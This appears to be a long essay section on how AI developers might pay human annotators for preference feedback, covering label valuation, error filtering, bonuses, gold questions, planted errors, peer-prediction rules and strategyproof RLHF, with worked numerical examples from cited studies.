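A developer may be able to find bad labels even if it can't price good ones. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, a variant of DPO that finds bad labels without any trusted labels for comparison.

During training, the method reduces the effect of improbable labels by multiplying each label's effect by p^γ, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the label and γ is a setting, normally 2. A label with a probability of 90 percent keeps 81 percent of its effect, while one at 10 percent keeps only 1 percent. If most labels are right, the wrong ones soon have little influence. After training, the developer uses a formula to estimate what fraction of the labels is wrong, then flags that fraction, starting with the least probable.

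Fujisawa and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pairs of short film-review texts, in which one text was clearly more positive than the other. They switched 40 percent of the labels at random. The method estimated that 24 percent were wrong and flagged about 2,370. Of those, 93 percent were wrong, but the method missed about 1,800 other wrong labels. Setting γ to 6 raised the estimate to 41 percent, close to the true 40 percent, but about 690 of the labels it then flagged were correct.

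Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, whose true error rate is unknown. They estimated that about 25 percent of the labels were noisy. Removing these labels improved the results of every training method they compared, with GPT-4 as the judge. So a developer can get a better model from an imperfect filter, because wrongly discarding a few labels does little harm to a large dataset.

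Diehl and Wilson's results also suggest that filtering is more stable than pricing. When they simulated dropping the least valuable 10 percent of each dataset, the choices they studied changed the outcome for only 2 to 5 percent of data points. But with 1,000 contributors, the filter would drop 100, and whether 20 to 50 people were kept or dropped would still depend on how the developer had set up the calculation.

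A flagged label isn't proof of carelessness either. Many of the pairs that Fujisawa and colleagues removed involved requests that a model should refuse, but both responses gave the information anyway, so the annotator had no good answer to choose. A model that has learned mostly from the majority can also find an honest minority opinion improbable, and tests with randomly switched labels can't show how often the method would mistake such an opinion for an error. Flags therefore justify checking someone's work, but not automatically docking their pay. A developer that checks the flagged labels, rejects the bad ones and pays the same for each of the rest follows much the same rule as the last row of the dividend table, and doesn't need to know how much any good label is worth.

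### The case for a rough valuation

Defenders of value-based pay can accept most of this and still argue that a rough valuation of large sources is good enough. Every payment rule involves some judgment of value. As Vincent and Hecht point out, a dividend that paid all Californians equally would treat each resident's data as worth the same and non-residents' data as worth nothing. Kopinor divides hundreds of millions of kroner using inexact sample surveys and negotiated percentages.

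Several of the problems also shrink when the sources are large. A few training runs are enough to detect the effect of a source that supplies a fifth of the data. The rule for small coalitions matters less if each source has enough comparisons to train a model alone. But the choice of score is still unsettled. Tamine and colleagues found that the estimated contributions of whole preference datasets varied with the reward model used to score the results.

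The developer could make a biased choice harder by announcing the score, the players, the treatment of small coalitions and the number of repeat runs before it collects any feedback. That would stop it from trying hundreds of settings and keeping the one it liked. It might still guess which setting would favour its friends, so contributors would need a say in the choice. Diehl and Wilson doubt that openness alone is enough, and suggest traceable records of the calculation, agreement among those affected, or regulations that limit the acceptable options. The developer could publish the rule but show the test questions only to an auditor, so that nobody could tailor their labels to the questions.

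An auditor could use a biased valuer's shortcuts to find the highest and lowest payment each source could get under any reasonable setting. Some checks need almost no computation, because when two scores are combined in a weighted average, a source's Shapley value is the same weighted average of its values under each score. A source worth $40 for helpfulness and $10 for harmlessness gets $25 if the two count equally, and $34 if helpfulness counts for 80 percent. Once the auditor has both sets of values, it can check every possible weighting without training another model. Tamine, Vono and colleagues used this to define a robustness score, based on how far the weights can move before a chosen number of pairs of contributors swap places in the ranking.

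### A test on real contributors

None of these studies valued the same people's preference labels under several measures. Fujisawa and colleagues used human labels, but to look for errors rather than to value each person's labels. The other studies used artificial data, small tables, images, or AI-labelled preference datasets. The obvious next step is to value the same people's labels under several measures that they and the developer have agreed on beforehand.

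The Community Alignment dataset would be a good place to start, since its annotators come from five countries. Treating each country as one player gives 31 coalitions, so training each coalition's model five times would take 155 runs. Researchers could then score every model for helpfulness, harmlessness, and how well it predicts the choices of new people in each country. They could also change the weights, drop the smallest coalitions or merge two countries into one player, all without further training.

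If Brazil's share stayed between 18 and 22 percent throughout, a developer could reasonably base a payment on it. A stable share would show that the payment doesn't depend on an arbitrary setting, though it wouldn't prove that the agreed measures capture everything the feedback is worth. If the share ranged from 5 to 35 percent, the choice of setting could matter more to Brazil's annotators than the labels they gave. Repeating the test with smaller and smaller groups would show how large a group has to be for its share to be stable. A developer could pay groups above that size by value and the people within them by the hour.

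## Does performance pay buy careful feedback?

An hourly wage pays careless annotators as much as careful ones, and a piece rate can pay them far more. If reading two long answers properly takes five minutes and picking one at random takes five seconds, an annotator who picks at random earns 60 times as much per hour on a piece rate as a careful one.

Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work but can't see how much effort the agent makes. Inspecting the product often helps, but a preference label records only which answer someone chose, so a coin toss can produce the same label as five minutes' thought.

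### Why a shared reward is weak

Suppose ten annotators share the value of a model equally. Each can raise that value by $10 by working carefully, at a cost to them of $4 in effort. If all ten take care, each gets $10 for $4 worth of effort. But an annotator's own care earns them only $1, a tenth of the $10 it adds, so it isn't worth the effort. If everyone reasons this way, nobody takes care and each ends up $6 worse off than if all had.

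Unequal shares don't solve the problem. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that when people can observe only a team's total output, no rule that always pays out all of it can get every member to make the efficient amount of effort. Border (2004), in a set of notes on this result also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why. At the efficient level, producing the last dollar of output takes about a dollar's worth of effort, so a member who lets output fall by $1 saves about $1 worth of effort. To deter this, the rule must cut that member's pay by at least $1. Because nobody knows who slacked, it must cut all ten members' pay by that much, or $10 in total. But a rule that pays out everything can cut total pay only by the $1 that output fell.

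One remedy is to withhold pay when the team misses its target. The developer could promise each annotator $5 if the model gains the full $100, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who slacks then loses $5 to save $4. Somebody outside the team has to keep the withheld money, which is why Holmstrom thought firms with separate owners would have an advantage over partnerships. A cooperative that distributes all its income has the same disadvantage as a partnership.

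This remedy is harsh, because everyone loses their pay if one person is careless. Members who expect somebody to slack have no reason to work. The developer also gains when one member is careless, since it keeps $90 instead of the $50 it keeps when all ten take care. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that the remedy doesn't generally work when members dislike risk. Rasmusen's alternative, which a cooperative would probably not vote for, is a "massacre" contract that pays out everything but punishes all members except one when the result is poor.

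### Checking labels that have no right answer

A developer that can check each person's work doesn't have to rely on the total. The usual method is to have an expert relabel a sample and see how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how well this works for preferences. They assumed that an annotator reads some fraction h of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert is then

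(1 + c × h) / 2

where c measures how clearly people prefer one response to the other. If careful annotators and experts each choose the same response 95 percent of the time, c is 0.81, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert in 90.5 percent of cases. If both groups split 60 to 40, c is only 0.04, and the careful annotator agrees in 52 percent of cases, against 50 percent for someone tossing a coin. To measure an agreement rate to within a standard error of one point, half that difference, the expert would have to relabel about 2,500 pairs.

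Real datasets mostly lie between these extremes. On three of the four that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an inspector would need roughly 100 to 500 labels to judge one annotator with reasonable confidence. The fourth needed far fewer, because one response was usually clearly better. These estimates are optimistic, since they assume the inspector knows how likely people are to prefer each response. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, assessing them weekly would mean inspecting a few hundred of those pairs. A company that could afford this could have the expert inspectors label the data themselves, though their labels would also need checking.

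Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing people some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same response. If careful annotators change their minds 1 percent of the time, someone who reads every pair carefully matches their earlier choice 99 percent of the time. Someone who reads 80 percent of the pairs and guesses on the rest matches 89 percent of the time, and someone who always guesses matches half the time. Each person is compared only with themselves, so an unusual opinion doesn't count against them. In the researchers' calculations, this method beat the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on a dataset with many close calls.

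The method works only if careless people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score without reading either. Swapping the order of the answers would catch people who always pick the first, but not those who always pick the longer one. A careful person who finds two answers equally good may also choose differently the second time.

Repeated pairs and gold questions don't suit ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts and usually aren't paid for their choices. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people choose the strong model 70 percent of the time and a user chooses it 52 percent of the time, the user is only a tenth of the way from guessing to full attention, and the developer can discard that user's labels. But a user who sincerely prefers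 the weaker model's style would also look inattentive.

### From checks to bonuses

Once the developer can check people, it can pay for good results. A two-level bonus pays a fixed amount to anyone who passes enough checks. A linear bonus pays a small amount for each check passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared both with an ideal in which the developer sees exactly how careful each person is.

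Bonuses fall short of the ideal because checks involve luck. A careful person can fail a few, and people who dislike risk want extra pay to accept that uncertainty. More checks reduce the role of luck, so with n checks, the developer's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a two-level bonus and 1/n for a linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore divides the loss by 4 with a linear bonus, but only by about 2.3 with a two-level one. Liu, Wang and colleagues proved that no other kind of bonus can shrink the loss faster than a linear one.

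The two-level bonus does worse because annotators respond to the accuracy of the checks. When the developer checks more labels, annotators can aim closer to the pass mark with little added risk of missing it, so some risk of losing the whole bonus remains. If annotators didn't mind risk at all, a linear bonus would match the ideal with a single check, but people who need the bonus for rent do mind risk.

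The type of check matters as well as the number. In this model, the information in one check is

c² / (1 − c²h²)

If careful annotators change their minds 1 percent of the time, c is 0.98 for repeated pairs. If they agree with an expert 80 percent of the time, c is 0.6 for expert checks. With these values, for someone who reads 90 percent of the pairs carefully, one repeated pair is as informative as eight or nine expert checks. The bonus needed also depends on c. On pairs that split people 60 to 40, a bonus for agreeing with an expert would have to be about 25 times as large as one for self-consistency to have the same effect on a worker indifferent to risk.

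These results come from a mathematical model and simulations based on real preference data, not from an experiment that paid annotators under the two kinds of bonus.

### Gold questions with 90 workers

Gold questions avoid the problem of close calls by using only pairs with a clear answer. A worker who guesses has a 25 percent chance of getting two out of two right, but less than a 0.1 percent chance of getting ten out of ten. Gold questions must also look like ordinary tasks, or people will take care only when they recognise one. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) pick them automatically by choosing the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the most certain tenth of these predictions matched the existing labels more than 90 percent of the time.

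They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine tasks, two of which were gold questions. For half of the participants, the gold questions looked like the other tasks. The other half got the same two questions with an added line stating which response to select. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both gold questions right. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven tasks.

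| Type of gold question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated better workers from worse ones more clearly, but the evidence is weak. The accuracy gap between workers who passed and those who failed was four points wider with these questions, or less than a third of one answer over seven tasks. Workers who failed were still right about four times in five, so rejecting all their work would discard many good labels.

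The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups were offered the same one. It does show that gold questions can help a developer find careful people, which is useful even if pay has no effect on them. The other seven tasks had fairly clear answers too, so passing may be weak evidence of how carefully someone handles a close call. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since workers can learn to recognise a small set.

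### What happened when buyers raised pay

Mason and Watts (2009) varied pay in two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Higher pay got people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. However, paying people for completing a quota got better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

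That leaves open whether paying for quality itself works. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) ran randomised experiments on the same platform and found that quality bonuses improved the work on some tasks. They also found that the exact pass mark for the bonus made little difference on those tasks. So a developer may not need a finely tuned contract, but it does need to know whether extra effort improves the answers on its task.

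Both studies predate chatbots, which give workers a new way to save effort. One of the Mercor workers mentioned earlier began asking chatbots to write difficult questions when time limits shrank. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes undisclosed chatbot use as an increasingly recognised problem in crowdsourced research. Buyers can disable copying and pasting, show the text as an image or tell workers not to use AI, but these measures only reduce the problem.

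A bonus can make feedback less careful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 165 US crowdworkers repeated annotation tasks from published papers. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots, but the crowdworkers still agreed with the original human coders less than language models did. The crowdworkers may have lacked training as much as effort. Either way, if a buyer pays for agreement with such coders, workers could earn more by submitting a chatbot's answers than by doing the task themselves.

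Gold questions and repeated pairs don't prevent this. Developers choose gold questions that are easy for a reward model, so a chatbot will probably get them right too, and it will often give the same answer when a pair comes up twice. These checks can catch guessing, but they can't show that a person formed an opinion.

Even people who are supposed to review AI suggestions tend to accept them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators, some of whom saw suggestions from a language model, labelled texts on subjective questions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and pulled their labels strongly towards the model's. Language models tested against these labels scored much higher than against labels from unaided people. A developer who paid for such labels would learn less about what people think and might not notice.

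### Paying people to correct an AI that is usually right

In many annotation jobs, the buyer supplies an AI suggestion and pays a person to correct it. Work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, shows that motivating people to check AI gets harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) calls this incentive collapse.

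Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p. A worker who makes effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches a mistake with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2 dollars. If the buyer pays R dollars for each correct final answer, the worker expects to gain

R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

The worker gets most of this by accepting every suggestion. Extra effort raises the expected bonus by p × R per unit and has a marginal cost of e, so the worker does best to choose e = p × R. The table shows what it takes to get an effort of 0.5, which costs the worker 12.5 cents.

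| | AI wrong on 10% of tasks | AI wrong on 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per correct answer | $5 | $50 |
| Expected payment per task | $4.75 | $49.75 |
| Accuracy without and with the effort | 90% and 95% | 99% and 99.5% |

With the better AI, the buyer pays almost $50 per task to raise accuracy by half a percentage point. Yin and colleagues proved that more elaborate rules can't avoid this if they depend only on whether answers are correct. Their proof covers random spot checks, ordinary gold questions and bonuses for agreeing with other workers. The required payment may grow more slowly under some of these rules, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

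The proof assumes that the buyer never takes money from workers. With p at 1 percent, a $50 fine for each wrong answer would also produce an effort of 0.5, and the expected fine would be only 25 cents a task. But a single missed error could cost someone on $15 an hour more than three hours' pay, so the fine solves the buyer's problem by putting a large risk on the worker.

Yin and colleagues propose that the buyer replace the AI's suggestion with a wrong one on a random fraction of tasks and pay a bonus for each planted error the worker corrects. Effort then equals the fraction of tasks with planted errors times the bonus, however accurate the AI is. If the buyer plants errors in 5 percent of tasks and pays $10 for each one caught, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the worker catches half of them. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per task.

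The buyer also has to pay for the planted tasks, which produce no new labels. It can easily make many of them by altering the AI's suggestions, but the resulting mistakes may look artificial. Genuine AI mistakes that people caught earlier look natural, but there may not be enough of them to reuse. If workers learn to recognise planted errors, they have less reason to check everything else. In the example, someone who thinks a task has only a 1 percent chance of containing a planted error would make an effort of 0.1 on it.

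Yin and colleagues simulated a version of this scheme that also chooses which items people should label. It cost about 80 percent less than the other methods they tried to reach the same precision on opinion survey data, and about 70 percent less on protein data. They assumed that workers would respond to the bonus as the formula predicts, so the savings depend on real workers doing the same.

The scheme also requires a correct answer. A developer could plant a false drug dose in a suggested answer, or suggest that a plainly dangerous response is the safer one. But it can't plant an error in a suggestion about whether a reply to a bereaved person should mention religion, because neither answer is wrong. Paying people to catch factual mistakes might also lead them to neglect everything else. If workers secretly use their own chatbots, the developer can't plant errors in the suggestions and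 must instead find tasks that those chatbots get wrong.

### Which pay scheme rewards care most

We can compare the schemes from earlier sections using the example of the ten annotators, each of whom can add $10 to the model's value with $4 worth of effort.

| Scheme | What one person gains by adding $10 |
|---|---|
| Hourly wage, with no checks | $0 |
| Licence fee fixed in advance | $0 until the next negotiation |
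| Equal share of the model's value | $1 |
| Shapley value | $10 if contributions are independent, $1 if they are useful only all together |
| Leave-one-out | $10 |

Leave-one-out does best because it pays each person the value of the model minus its value without their labels. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on how careful they are, so they are paid everything their care adds. Holmstrom's result doesn't rule this out, because leave-one-out payments don't have to add up to the value of the model.

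The Shapley value does pay out the whole value, but calculating it requires the value of every coalition, not just the total. When part of the value requires several people, it splits that part equally among them, which dilutes each person's reward for improving it. Much of the value of preference labels is probably like this, since a reward model needs a couple of thousand comparisons before it learns much.

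Overlapping feedback creates a different problem. In the running example, suppose careless labels are worthless and B and C are both careful. A's care adds nothing to the model's value, yet the Shapley value pays A $20 for it, while leave-one-out pays nothing. So under leave-one-out, A and B would each rather let the other do the careful work, and if both are careless, the value of the model falls from $90 to $30.

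In practice, random variation between training runs would swamp all of these rewards for individual annotators. In the earlier example, this variation was about a hundred times the effect of one person's labels. If the developer paid $100 for that effect and estimated it from one run with the labels and one without, the typical error in the payment would be more than $14,000. Annotators couldn't see a connection between their care and their pay. Paying by value makes more sense for a large organisation, which can also check its own members' work.

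For individuals, an hourly wage with direct checks on their work is more promising, even if the checks never change the hourly rate. An annotator who earns $10 an hour more than they could elsewhere, and expects another 300 hours of work, would lose $3,000 if dismissed for carelessness. That is a much stronger incentive than most bonuses, but it disappears if the vendor is likely to cancel the project next week. It also depends on checks that can distinguish carelessness from disagreement.

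### A trial to settle it

A vendor could test whether bonuses make feedback more careful by randomly assigning annotators on the same project to four groups. One would get the ordinary hourly wage, another a bonus for self-consistency, and a third a bonus for catching planted errors. The fourth would get an hourly wage raised by the average bonus, to show whether any improvement came from the bonus or just from better pay. Half of each group would also get generous time limits, since haste may cause more carelessness than the form of pay does.

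The researchers would need to measure care in ways that don't affect pay. They could give everyone hidden repeats and planted errors with no bonus attached. They could also train a reward model on each group's labels and test how well it predicts a separate panel's choices. They should compare the range of opinions in each group, in case the bonuses make people more conventional. The trial should last several weeks, because workers need time to learn to get round the checks.

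With 200 annotators in each group and 30 hidden repeats per person, the trial could detect a difference in self-consistency of about three percentage points, assuming people's true match rates have a standard deviation of about eight points. If each person worked 20 hours at $25 an hour, basic wages would total $400,000, less than the price of the small data contract in Lambert's example.

If the higher wage or the longer time limits worked as well as the bonuses, developers could drop the bonuses. If a bonus raised self-consistency but the reward model didn't get better at predicting the panel's choices, workers had probably learned to pass the check without reading more carefully. A bonus would be worth paying if it improved those predictions more than spending the same money on extra labels would.

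## Does pay buy honest feedback when there is no right answer?

An annotator can read two answers carefully, form a clear opinion and then report the opposite, for two main reasons. Some annotators want to earn more, because the buyer pays better for certain reports. Others want to steer the model, because they will use it or care how it treats people. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 ways of paying for honest reports in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and treated the two motives separately, because someone who cares about the buyer's decision needs different incentives from someone who only wants the money. Gold questions help with neither motive, because either answer to a divisive question could be sincere.

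### Paying people to agree

Suppose a developer shows annotators a religious and a secular reply to a message about bereavement. Thirty percent prefer the religious reply and 70 percent prefer the secular one. The developer pays $1 whenever an annotator's choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Someone who honestly chooses the religious reply earns 30 cents on average, but would earn 70 cents by choosing the secular one. If the whole minority switches to the secular reply, everyone earns $1 every time, and the developer gets a dataset with no sign that the minority exists.

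The same thing happens with facts that few people know. In Lehmann's example, players of an image-labelling game earn points when their descriptions match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

According to *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agreement pay does work if each annotator believes, after forming an opinion, that a colleague is more likely to share it than not. That belief is plausible when responses differ in quality and people judge that quality imperfectly, as when mathematicians rank proofs by clarity. The paper proposes paying annotators for the share of pairs that they and a colleague put in the same order. If two people rank three proofs and disagree only about the bottom two, they agree on two of the three pairs. Under these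 conditions, an honest ranking gives an annotator the best chance of reaching any given payment.

The proof assumes that, before reading the responses, annotators have no reason to expect one to rank above another. That assumption fails when an annotator knows that most colleagues prefer secular replies. Paying for agreement therefore suits questions of quality better than questions that divide people in predictable ways.

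Paying for agreement may also strongly affect people with no firm view. No payment can make them report an opinion they don't have, but a bonus for agreement encourages them to guess the popular one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators answer without having an opinion, or make one up from cues in the question. When they removed the least consistent annotators from the data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

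### Paying for what an answer predicts

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, pays annotators for what their answers reveal about other people's answers. An annotator's own opinion is some evidence of what others think. Suppose annotators who prefer the religious reply think there is a 44 percent chance that a colleague prefers it too, while those who prefer the secular reply think there is a 24 percent chance that a colleague prefers the religious one. The developer knows both figures and proceeds as follows.

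1. It treats a vote for the religious reply as a forecast of 44 percent, and a vote for the secular reply as a forecast of 24 percent.
2. It picks a colleague at random and checks which reply that person chose.
3. It pays $1 minus the squared error of the forecast.

Under peer prediction, an annotator who prefers the religious reply expects 75.4 cents from an honest vote and 71.4 cents from a false one. Under agreement pay, the same person would expect 44 cents from an honest vote and 56 cents from a false one. Peer prediction therefore pays more for honesty even when people think they are in the minority, though only four cents more in this case.

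The calculation works only if annotators hold the beliefs the developer attributes to them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to using the method in practice.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, gets the beliefs from the annotators themselves. They say which reply they prefer and predict what share of people will choose each. An answer then earns

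log(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

with a separate reward for accurate predictions. The average is a geometric mean, and answers earn more when they turn out to be more common than people predicted. An annotator who prefers the religious reply expects 44 percent to choose it, but expects the average prediction to be only about 31 percent, because people who prefer the secular reply predict 24. If that is right, an honest vote scores 0.34 and a false one −0.17.

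If everyone has read a survey that puts the share at 30 percent, they all predict 30 percent, so both answers score zero and the incentive disappears. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec also found that the reward for honesty shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons. People often do this in preference data, as the South African example showed.

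The serum also needs many people to judge the same pair, and each person has to answer two questions instead of one. Researchers have designed versions that work with as few as two people, but Lehmann finds that such improvements usually make the rules harder to understand.

### Subtracting agreement by chance

Another approach uses many pairs and doesn't ask for predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed it in 2013, and *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes the payment. Two annotators earn a reward for agreeing on the same pair, minus a deduction if their answers to different pairs also agree. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two answers.

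Suppose half the messages are about birthdays and half about bereavement. A typical annotator chooses the secular reply 90 percent of the time for birthdays and 50 percent for bereavement, which averages to 70 percent overall. The table shows how often different strategies match a typical honest colleague. The score is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points.

| How the annotator answers | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
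|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, with typical opinions | 66% | 58% | 8 |
| Always secular | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Always religious | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Secular for birthdays, religious for bereavement | 70% | 50% | 20 |

An annotator who always chooses the secular reply now earns nothing, even though this matches colleagues' answers more often than answering honestly does. Unfortunately, a devout annotator who sincerely prefers the religious reply every time also earns nothing, because the formula treats anyone who always gives the same kind of answer as if they hadn't read the replies.

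The last row is also a problem because annotators who ignore their own opinions and answer by topic earn more than twice as much as honest ones. The proof that honesty pays best assumes that annotators know only their own opinion of each pair, but they can also see what the message is about. Chen and colleagues warn that many peer prediction rules can fail when people know more than the buyer asks them to report.

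Annotators could do even better by agreeing to always choose the longer reply. If half of the longer replies are religious, the annotators match on every identical pair and on half of the different ones, for a score of 50.

In the running example of A, B and C, chance correction would probably leave C earning the least for the most valuable labels, because A and B tend to agree with each other while C has no colleague with a similar background. The developer could compare people only with others from their own community, but then it would have to hire several people from C's community.

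### When only the best scores earn a bonus

Under these rules, honest answers earn the most on average, but that may not be enough to encourage honesty if the buyer gives a prize for high scores instead. For example, *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) describes a study that gave $5 to the 10% of participants with the highest truth serum scores.

A prize that goes only to the highest scorers can make lying attractive. The peer truth serum, another peer prediction rule, pays more for matching on a rare answer. With a 30–70 split between the religious and secular replies, a match on the religious reply pays $3.33 and one on the secular reply pays $1.43. An honest annotator earns $1.20 a pair on average, against $1 for someone who always votes for the religious reply. But the honest annotator gets the $3.33 only 13 percent of the time, while the one who always votes religious gets it 30 percent of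 the time and so may have a better chance of a top score.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, looked for scoring rules under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score, provided that colleagues are honest too. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk. One simple method is a lottery in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize. But a single draw discards much of the information in the score. When pay is based on agreement over 100 questions, it reduces the reward's sensitivity to effort, relative to luck, to a tenth of what it was. Splitting the questions into batches and holding a draw for each recovers part of the loss.

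Zhang, Pennock and colleagues' new rule, enforced agreement, fixes how often each answer can count. With ten pairs, the developer might require five religious and five secular choices. If someone chooses the secular reply seven times, the software switches two of those seven, picked at random, to religious and then pays for agreement, so people gain nothing by over-reporting the popular answer. The researchers proved that for questions with two possible answers, honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score, as long as a colleague is more likely to hold an opinion when the person answering holds it. With three or more answers, this is no longer true for every score.

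The rules were tested on simulated annotators whose answers followed patterns in two real datasets, one of judgments about whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis and one of opinions on the sentiment of 300 tweets. A simulation with 50 annotators and 500 tasks calculated what each rule would cost a buyer who wanted a certain level of effort. Enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores was the cheapest, and its advantage grew with the effort required. The simulated annotators responded to the incentives exactly as the theory predicts, so the tests can't show whether real people would be honest. Enforced agreement also can't stop an annotator who knows which reply most people prefer on each pair from giving that answer instead of an honest one.

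### People who learned to give the same answer

The best evidence on real behaviour comes from *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), an experiment with about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each round, players secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from one randomly chosen house, then reported to a clown which they had. The two types of house gave out the sweets in different proportions, so a player's own sweet gave a clue to what the others had. The clown paid players according to how their reports compared.

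In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Players couldn't talk to one another, but they could see a summary of earlier reports. If everybody told the truth, each would expect 91 cents a round. If everybody reported M&M's regardless of what they had, each would get $1.50. By the end, the whole group was reporting M&M's in about 46 percent of the games and telling the truth in only 5 percent.

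Changing the payments didn't restore honesty. When agreeing on either sweet paid the same, players in 36 percent of games settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In another version, identical reports earned only 15 cents, while honesty would have earned 50. Players mostly avoided identical reports, but no game ended with everyone telling the truth. By contrast, two thirds of the people paid a flat 90 cents a round were honest throughout.

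The comparison favours flat pay somewhat. The players on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's reports, and honesty took no effort because they only had to name a sweet. Small groups that meet for 20 rounds can also learn to coordinate more easily than thousands of annotators who never meet the same colleague twice. But annotators who share a group chat could agree on a rule in one message.

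Lehmann points out that most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum didn't test the formula. The researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain the scoring. This message often helped. In one study, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically give to charity said 77 percent. Those making real donations gave 44 percent, and those told that honesty paid said 47 percent. In another study, the same message worked no better than warning people about the tendency to give respectable answers.

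The message that honesty earns the most may also be untrue, because it holds only if everyone else is honest and the formula's assumptions are correct. Annotators who work for the same vendor for months might notice this. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these mechanisms, and that simpler ones deserve more attention.

In a trial, Karger and colleagues told some forecasters that they would earn the most by predicting a skilled team's forecasts. Those forecasters were about as accurate as others who were paid according to what really happened. This method depends on a reference group that people trust to be right, but nobody is an authority on questions such as whether a stranger would want a religious reply.

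### Misreporting to steer the model

A person with no money at stake may still want to change the result. Suppose you and two other people rate how readily a model should mention religion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer uses the average. The others say 0.3 and 0.5, and your true view is 0.8. Answering 0.8 gives an average of 0.53, but answering 1.0 raises it to 0.60, which is closer to your view.

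If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 0.5 whether you say 0.8 or 1.0. You could move it only by reporting less than 0.5, which would take it further from your view. So the median is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by misreporting. On a single scale, even a group that lies together can't make all its members better off. But the median doesn't reflect how far away the people on either side are, or how strongly they feel.

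Models have many qualities, which gives people more ways to manipulate the result. In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), one of two labellers cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. The developer estimates what each wants and picks the response with the highest total benefit.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total benefit |
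|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cold response | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the developer picks the balanced response. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out, so the developer picks the cold response. The first labeller then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, one dishonest labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

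### What strategyproofness costs

Preventing this kind of manipulation can greatly reduce the labellers' total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method can give k labellers as little as 1/k of the best achievable total. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which leaves only two kinds of strategyproof rule in this setting. One always follows a particular person, whose wishes may be the opposite of everyone else's. The other chooses between two outcomes fixed in advance, both of which may be useless.

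The bound describes the worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by adding an assumption. Their method estimates how much each labeller values each quality, takes the median for each quality, and chooses the model that does best under a cautious estimate based on those medians. The limit on what a labeller can gain by lying roughly halves when each labeller gives four times as many labels. With enough labellers and enough labels from each, the chosen model approaches the best one for the group.

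The method assumes that a developer can adjust each quality independently. That may be reasonable for warmth and accuracy, but a model can't be both brief and exhaustive. The method also needs more labels per person as the group grows. With ten times as many labellers, each would have to supply about 100 times as many labels to keep one part of the error bound the same.

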